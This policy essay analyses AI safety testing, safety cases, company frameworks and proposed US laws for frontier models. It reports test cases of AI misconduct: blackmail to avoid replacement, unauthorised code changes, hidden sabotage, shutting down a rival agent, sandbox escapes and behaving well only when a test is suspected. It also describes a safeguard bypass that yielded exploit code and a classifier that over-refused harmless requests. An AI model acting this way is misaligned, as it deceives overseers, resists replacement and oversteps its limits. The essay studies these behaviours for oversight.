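Visible reasoning is still worth reading, and AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace it. But it is much more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Testers should throw out the score if a model writes that it will answer badly on purpose, but they learn less from finding nothing suspicious than they would have a year earlier. A law that accepted innocent-looking reasoning as proof of a fair test would therefore grow weaker with each new generation of models.

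### Training towards the test

A developer that knows a test can train its model to do well on it. Anthropic's blackmail test, published in 2025, put models in a fictional company where they faced replacement. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later models scored zero after Anthropic changed its training. Anthropic cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have affected the result, and that a score of zero did not guarantee safety in other situations.

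New situations did produce new failures. In simulations run by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, leading models changed code without permission, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with its assigned work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures, and they warned that 20 runs per model were too few to rank the models by safety. The Gemini result also cannot show whether Anthropic's training worked only on blackmail, because Anthropic did not train Gemini.

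Publishing the exact test is fair to developers because they know what to expect, but it also lets them train for it, on purpose or by accident. A regulator could instead publish the danger being tested and the pass mark, while keeping the scenarios secret and changing them regularly.

### Changes after release

A test covers a model with a particular set of tools at a particular time. After release, users add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and work through many steps. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that scaffolding remains a key factor in what leading systems can do. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, agents with tools such as search and code execution are becoming more useful for parts of biological design. So a model that was harmless when it could only answer questions may become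 dangerous as part of a system built after the test.

Safeguards can also fail after a test. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anyone who relied on the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons during that time was relying on safeguards that did not fully work. The company has since revised the rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

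A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a wider safety margin before release than one that runs the model on its own computers, because only the second developer can repair the safeguards or withdraw the model afterwards.

### Weighing tests with other evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries, including car making and health care, later adopted it. The developer first makes a claim, such as that a model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen. It then offers evidence, such as a laboratory trial in which novices failed. Finally, it must argue that the evidence supports the claim, for example by explaining why the novices resembled real attackers and why better tools would not have changed the result.

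A test score alone is evidence without an argument linking it to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example of an AI safety case for this gap, because it supports a claim of no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument. The paper also objects that AI developers mostly write safety cases for finished models and treat a model as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. To show that an aircraft is safe, engineers point to the decisions they made throughout its design as well as to tests without a crash, and they keep checking the aircraft until it leaves service.

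According to the LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage was the first time a developer made something like a safety case for a model. In its August 2026 report, which has a similar form, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this claim only partly on behaviour tests. It also relies on its experience with earlier models, on experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models badly, and on what it knows about how it trained the current ones.

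Anthropic thinks each of these lines of evidence, on its own, makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if models behave well whenever they suspect a test, both the tests of the current model and much of the experience with earlier ones could be misleading. A reviewer should therefore judge each piece of evidence and also look for weaknesses they share.

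### METR's review of October 2026

Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of the August report and describe their work as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that the company has since announced for independent evaluators. By contrast, METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 also drew on METR's own measurements of the model, outside research and further nonpublic evidence from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

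Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, which did not alter the review's conclusions.

Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the change to the models' behaviour in controlled tests. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

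METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods would probably have produced it either way.

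METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Evidence about a model's inclination to cause harm comes from behaviour tests, which the models may recognise, and from training methods that nobody fully understands. Evidence about safeguards depended on monitoring that METR had reason to doubt. If a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating holds even if the company is wrong about the model's inclinations and the safeguards.

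But this argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic would need a better case for releasing a more capable successor, even if it behaved exactly as well in every test. Much of the evidence for limited ability also comes from tests that models are beginning to saturate. If a policy required only the final rating, the lab would report "low" without revealing that the main reason for it was temporary.

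### Whether a safety case is still minimal

One objection is that a policy stops being minimal once it requires a safety case. A score is easy to put into law because officials can name the test and the cut-off, check that the developer ran it, and penalise a release that breaks the rule. A safety case is an argument, and nobody can specify in advance what makes an argument good enough. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and checking it takes expertise that few officials have. A company accused of arguing badly can also reply that experts disagree.

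Critics of existing safety arguments give this objection some support. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz observes that the policy rests on flexibility and a "strong argument" and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves decisions the developer has already made. They cite the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

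Outsiders can still check an argument and reject it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Enforcement is harder, since no law attached any consequence to that finding.

Interpreting scores also takes more judgement than the objection implies. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, and people still disagreed about whether the company had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it had, based on her reading of the evidence and the company's policy. Whoever runs a fixed test, usually the developer, also has to decide how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, which runs to count and how wide the margin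 should be. A safety case at least requires the developer to explain those decisions.

A short list of tests can serve as the minimum requirement for a safety case. The law would treat good and bad results differently because they prove different things. A dangerous result on any listed test would trigger the safeguards, however persuasive the rest of the developer's argument was. The developer would need good results for release, and would also have to explain why those results are credible.

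That explanation could be short. For each pass, the developer would state how it elicited the ability, how far the score was below the threshold, how often the model seemed to recognise the test, whether training had included similar tasks, and what later changes would require a new test. An official can see whether an answer is missing or false without judging the whole case. For instance, Anthropic would have to report the low rate of sandbox escapes it found for Mythos 5.2 together with how often the model suspected it was being tested.

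Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case depends on arguments that fit the particular system and change with it. A minimal policy partly avoids this problem because it fixes only the tests and the questions, and developers still make their own arguments. But developers might treat the minimum as all they have to do and write the rest of the safety case as a formality.

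How serious that would be depends on the policy's purpose. If the policy is meant to inform the public, publishing the results with honest answers to these questions achieves most of that, even when the wider argument is poor. If it is meant to stop dangerous releases, the minimum tests catch only models that show the danger during a test. For a model that hides it, the release decision depends on the rest of the safety case and on whether the reviewers have the power to block the release.

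## What makes a small policy credible

A safety policy is credible if people expect the lab to follow it even when doing so hurts the lab. It is hard to tell which policies are credible while models are far below the thresholds, because following a policy then requires little more than running the tests. The differences appear when a model fails a test a few weeks before its release, with customers waiting and a rival about to launch something similar.

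Suppose a delay would cost a developer $600 million, and the developer thinks a forbidden release has a 50 percent chance of being discovered. A fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to deter this developer, because the expected penalty is only half the fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 1,200 times too small. Lawsuits, bad publicity and angry staff also discourage violations, but a developer may decide to accept them.

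Credibility depends on who sets the standard, who tests the model, who sees the results and what happens if it fails. Under a voluntary framework, the developer decides all of this. A law can assign any of these decisions to someone else without adding many tests.

### What companies changed in their own frameworks

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the spring of 2025. According to Anthropic's list of updates, the March version clarified which abilities would require stronger safeguards than its current standard, ASL-3. The May version narrowed ASL-3, which had required protection against theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text also excluded other sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model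 it protected under ASL-3.

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's announcement (2026) also promised more transparency and accountability, and some duties became stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets rules for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. Anthropic had also promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. By July 8, the policy had reached Version 3.4.

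Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, which California and New York then used as a model for their laws. But he thinks Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

OpenAI loosened its release rules in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

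In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it made the changes to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and to strengthen the requirements for reducing them. The old and new rules are hard to compare directly, because the old rules rated a model's risk after safeguards, while the new levels describe its abilities before them. The clause about rivals is easier to judge. It lets the least careful company weaken the standard for the others.

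The same update moved political persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in campaigns and lobbying. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The new document's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, so a legal standard led OpenAI to restore a danger it had removed from its own list.

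In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind voluntarily added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers and set a threshold for it. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The company attributed the changes to lessons from earlier versions and work with outside experts.

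Across the three companies, duties to report and review mostly grew, while Anthropic and OpenAI weakened the rules that could have stopped a release. Some revision is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 could have set every threshold correctly. But a company usually decides whether to revise a rule when it already knows a good deal about its next model.

Even if a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the developer can loosen the framework and then comply with the new version. The FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require a large developer to publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days of making it. Legislators could go further and allow looser rules only for models whose training starts after the amendment.

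### One failing model under four designs

Imagine a model called Heron, which its developer plans to release in a month. In a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in for a pathogen, 9 of 20 novices who use Heron finish the work, compared with 1 of 20 without it. Heron normally refuses requests for help with this kind of work, but outside testers get around its safeguards after two days. Nobody knows of a group planning an attack. The developer thinks the safeguards are good enough and expects to lose $20 million for each day of delay.

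Four proposals from 2026 would treat Heron differently. Legislators wrote the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI wrote a blueprint for a federal law. Anthropic published a framework in June and later drafted a bill. The bill became public in October through a leak to Politico, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who sees the results | What can follow a failure |
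|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, with details from the Commerce Department | The developer, then a licensed verifier | The department; the public sees a redacted report | An order from the commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's June framework | The law names the dangers; the developer writes its own framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The public, with redactions | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on use |
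| Anthropic's October draft | The law, with almost no power for officials to add rules | The developer, then a registered evaluator | The department hears of imminent risks within 72 hours | Suspension by a judge, if the risk is imminent |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A government centre, working with developers | The government centre | The public, through the developer | Recommendations, and liability if severe harm occurs |

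Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron's developer would have to hire a verifier if the company was large enough. The Commerce Department would license verifiers after checking their independence and proposed methods. The verifier would see unredacted records and send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result from the department. The developer would have 14 days to describe its remedies, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge them. A redacted report would reach the public within 30 days.

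The verifier would have to decide whether Heron's expected benefits outweigh the expected loss from a catastrophe. Suppose Heron would bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and an attack it made possible would cost $500 billion. Heron then passes if the chance of such an attack is below 4 percent. At 2 percent the expected loss is $10 billion, and at 6 percent it is $30 billion.

A verifier cannot determine from the laboratory trial which of those probabilities is right, because that depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and whether they can get materials. The standard also permits more risk as models become more useful. If Heron's benefits doubled to $40 billion, it could pass with a risk of almost 8 percent. But a rule that ignored benefits could keep a model off the market over a tiny risk, even if the model would speed up vaccine research.

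If the verifier found Heron's safeguards inadequate but did not consider the risk imminent, the developer could still release the model. The bill would fine a developer for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or filing a misleading response, but it lists no fine for failing the standard itself. Officials have yet to write the department's regulations, which might require corrective action in some circumstances.

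A finding of imminent risk would start a much faster process. The verifier would have to refer Heron to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then provisionally suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. Heron could therefore stay off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding.

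The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A lawsuit would not automatically put Heron back on sale. A judge could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

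Violating an order would bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. Heron's developer loses twice that by waiting, so the fine alone would not deter it. The bill also provides for court injunctions and for up to 10 years in prison for people who wilfully break an order, and executives are unlikely to risk prison to avoid a delay.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a government agency could act without finding that a risk was imminent. It could act if the developer had failed to publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was not independent, was not qualified, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The laboratory trial and the broken safeguards could support such a finding about Heron.

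Anthropic suggests that legislators could let the agency fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The phrase "as deployed" suggests that the agency would often act after a release. Evaluators would review risk reports that can be six months apart, so Heron might be on sale for months before anyone outside the company published a judgment on it.

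The menu also includes limits on the agency. Legislators could require it to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. The second limit would prevent the agency from acting on Heron if the developer and its evaluator both called the risk low, even if government scientists had run the trial themselves. Anthropic offers such limits because enforcement could be overbroad or politically selective. It also proposes fast appeals and equal treatment of models with equal abilities.

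Anthropic's October draft is narrower. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets California's threshold for a catastrophe and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the risk met this standard. Without a known attacker, the department would probably struggle to show that the danger from Heron was imminent.

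In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode on further obstacles. The department would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. The draft would also stop states from suspending models themselves. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

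Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared the process to emergency court orders over workplace or chemical hazards. He argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also noted that the draft lets a court halt a model's internal use, which the June framework had not clearly allowed. Mowshowitz welcomed that change but rejected the comparison, because a workplace accident does not threaten permanent loss of control over the future.

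OpenAI's blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test Heron before release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. The centre could recommend better safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release Heron anyway. It could also release Heron if the centre missed its deadline.

OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to let companies improve their models through repeated releases. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that there is value in keeping a government censor out of the process, but objects that granting permission automatically at the deadline gives the least protection when the centre is busiest. It suggests a limited extension instead. OpenAI would also keep developers liable for severe harm, which gives Heron's developer a reason to be careful, though a lawsuit could not undo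 an epidemic.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

A laboratory trial can show that a model would help an attacker, but not when an attack will happen. If "imminent" means an attack is about to happen, officials would need intelligence about a particular group before they could act on Heron's results. An attacker might spend six months preparing a weapon and need the model mainly in the first three, so an order in the sixth month would come too late to prevent most of Heron's help.

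The FRONTIER Act allows a broader reading because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk has to be present or near, but the disaster itself could be further away. On this reading, a model that can already coach novices and has weak safeguards poses an imminent risk as soon as the public can use it. A cautious commerce secretary might still prefer the narrower reading, and a developer would argue for it in court. Legislators could settle which reading applies by adding a sentence to the definition.

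Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. For Heron, officials might order the developer to repair the safeguards, or allow access only for vetted laboratories until a second team had tried to break the safeguards. These steps are much less disruptive than a suspension, so the law could require less evidence for them.

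The case for waiting until a risk is imminent is based on distrust of the officials who would hold the power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's October draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he concedes that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if a president could use them against a company they disliked. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, so the company had particular reason to worry.

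Requiring a risk to be imminent is a crude protection against such abuse, because a hostile official can call any risk imminent and a conscientious one may hesitate to. A published test with a stated threshold addresses both problems. Suppose novices using a model may outperform novices without it by no more than a set margin. A developer can then show a judge that its model passed, and an official can act on a failure without predicting an attack.

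A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage also excludes near misses. Mowshowitz cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It fell below the threshold, but he thinks any reasonable person would want the company to report it. Cimino replied that the October draft would require reports when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and that Anthropic was considering stricter rules on incidents.

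Delaying a model's release by a month costs the developer money but disrupts no customers. Once the model is released, hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on it, so suspending it would harm them too. It is therefore reasonable to require less evidence to delay a release than to withdraw a model. None of the four proposals clearly makes this distinction.

### An order without an agreed test

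In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two models without any of these procedures. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

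Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

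On this account, the government withdrew a model for something that competing models could also do. The account comes from Anthropic, the company under investigation, which had a strong interest in making the bypass look minor. But Anthropic also reports that the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had experts who could have assessed the problem, but no rule required it to wait for their assessment or follow it.

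The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the order unprecedented. In three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely does not count as an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

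Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence. But it considered a worldwide restriction on every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose, to be unprecedented. On June 26, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day.

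Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. As a result, users get more refusals of harmless programming requests. Nobody had announced in advance that a 99 percent success rate would be enough.

The company has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for such bypasses. It would rate how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. A law could attach a consequence to a given score, but that law would also bind the companies drafting the scale.

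The order shows that a government can act within days. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, but through a formal procedure that a developer can quickly challenge. He objects to the government's improvised handling of Fable 5, which he believes damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have had to state its preliminary basis, the conduct that created the risk and the conditions for lifting the order.

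It is less clear whether the new proposals would prevent another such order. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure, but they might still invoke export controls on other grounds, such as foreign espionage. CNA reports that Anthropic's October draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending models, but Cimino has said that the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place.

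### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A clear standard has little effect if the developer can choose who applies it. Evaluator shopping means looking for the evaluator that will ask the least or judge most generously. It can succeed even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 30 percent chance of clearing Heron. If the developer privately consults five, the chance that at least one will clear it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. The public then sees only the favourable report.

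Being paid by the developer gives an evaluator another reason to be generous, since an evaluator that delivers bad news may not be hired again. Both the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits and Anthropic's October draft forbid payment that depends on the result. This stops a developer from paying for a particular finding, but an evaluator may still worry about losing next year's contract.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a stronger remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two roughly equal groups and followed them for two years.

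One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the readings auditors reported were just below the limit.

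Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report a violating factory as compliant. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That drop is modest compared with the normal differences between factories, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements each contributed.

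The conflict of interest is much the same in AI. A developer that chooses its evaluator wants a result on the favorable side of a threshold, and the evaluator wants to be hired again. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer, such as METR, depends on it for access to models and staff.

Other features of the trial apply less well to frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. With so few labs and a shortage of qualified evaluators, random assignment might only rotate the same two or three evaluators among them. The institute suggests that at this scale government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently than a new private industry could.

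The auditors in Gujarat could also measure what they were supposed to report. A second engineer can repeat a measurement taken with an instrument in a chimney. AI evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model finds software flaws, but they have no comparable instrument for hidden aims. Better incentives make people report what they know, but an evaluator may not know whether a model is dangerous.

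Factories had reason to respond to accurate audits because the state regulator could punish serious violations, including by closing a plant. An accurate report on Heron would have less effect under OpenAI's blueprint, where the developer can publish the finding and release the model anyway. The trial therefore supports combining independent evaluation with enforcement, but provides little evidence about evaluation alone.

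Anthropic's June framework comes closest to the Gujarat reforms. It suggests that the government rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. Companies could pay into a common fund, and evaluators might have to wait before taking a job at a developer. The October draft did not make all of these suggestions mandatory. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but not get a licence. Bullock warned that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Cimino said the company was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping.

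The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be licensed, and a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. It can keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the developer still chooses its verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a verifier's main incentive to be careful is the threat of losing its licence.

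Repeat measurements may be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to use in AI. The FRONTIER Act already lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, though it doesn't require random checks. If a verifier submits 40 test results a year, five of them false, and the government repeats eight of the tests, chosen at random, it has about a 69 percent chance of repeating at least one that had a false result. The checks work only if the government's team can run the same tests on the same version of the model, so the law would have to make developers keep that version available.

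## Whether labs can comply

Independent checks on evaluators do little good if developers cannot meet the duty being evaluated. Fining labs for missing an impossible duty makes nobody more careful, and officials who know it is impossible will probably stop enforcing it. Legislators therefore need to distinguish duties that labs cannot meet from those they would prefer to avoid.

### Five checks

A developer can comply with a duty if the duty passes five checks:

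1. A method exists for doing what the duty requires, and the result is good enough to act on.
2. The method fits the developer's release schedule.
3. The developer can bear the cost.
4. There are enough qualified people, both inside the lab and outside it.
5. The developer can tell in advance whether it will comply.

According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's code of practice requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights within five days. Any developer that has noticed the theft can do that. Labs could not comply with a requirement to prove that a model has no hidden aims, because no existing test can prove it. A three-month laboratory trial before every release would be possible with existing methods, but few labs could fit it into their schedules.

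### How long tests take

A computer can grade a set of biology questions in hours. Anthropic's exercise on novel weapons gave participants 16 hours, so a lab could probably organise a similar one in a few weeks. A laboratory trial takes much longer. The research group Active Site ran a large one from June to August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results came out in February 2026, after the leading labs had replaced the models in the trial.

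Labs could not run a trial like that for every release, but they could run one for each major generation of models and use the result to interpret cheaper tests. If novices got no help from a model that scored 60 on a set of laboratory questions, a later model that scores 55 is probably no more dangerous in this respect. The comparison becomes unreliable if the later model has new tools or scores higher than the model in the trial.

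Outside evaluators have often had little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's models had only days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 that spring. The EU code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. That would not have been enough for METR's 2026 study of automated research at Anthropic, which took about eleven weeks and covered one danger at one company. Kodama and Chen say evaluators should also get enough computing power and engineering help, and may need a version of the model with minimal safeguards.

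### Money and people

Most covered developers can afford the tests. If a full test for one danger costs $2 million, as in the earlier screening example, testing for all four costs $8 million per model. A lab that releases a model every eight weeks, or 6.5 a year, would spend $52 million a year. That is more than 10 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin. If the lab fully tested only two models a year, it would spend $16 million, or about 3 percent.

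Delaying a model's release can cost a lab far more than the tests themselves. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model in the earlier example, expected to lose $20 million for each day of delay. Six weeks of testing would cost it $840 million in lost sales, plus $8 million for the tests.

California's law takes much less work to obey because it mainly requires documents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer that already publishes the required information in its system cards meets the law's transparency duties for new models. That developer's main extra work is writing the framework, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and any incident reports.

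Qualified people are harder to find than money. Britain launched the forerunner of its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on tests of more than 30 models over about two years. Five labs that each released a model every eight weeks would produce about that many in one year.

The American centre started with far less money. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, enough for full tests of one model at the prices above. The centre has since signed voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). These agreements give it access to models, but a law that required labs to submit every new model to the centre would also have to fund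 more staff.

### Telling in advance whether a release complies

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect and concerned the meaning of a developer's own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at this level to protect against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

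OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report for the release. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

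If OpenAI is right about the wording, its duty depended on an ability that nobody could measure properly, so neither the company nor the state could be sure whether the release was legal. But OpenAI created this feasibility problem, since it wrote the framework and could have changed the text before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Legislators could prevent this defence with two short rules. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a safety law could treat unclear frameworks the same way. It could also presume that a model has an ability unless the developer has an adequate test showing otherwise.

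The public can't work out how many developers comply with SB 53. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish information about safety incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form. A lack of announced fines is therefore weak evidence that developers comply.

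### The Hugging Face attack

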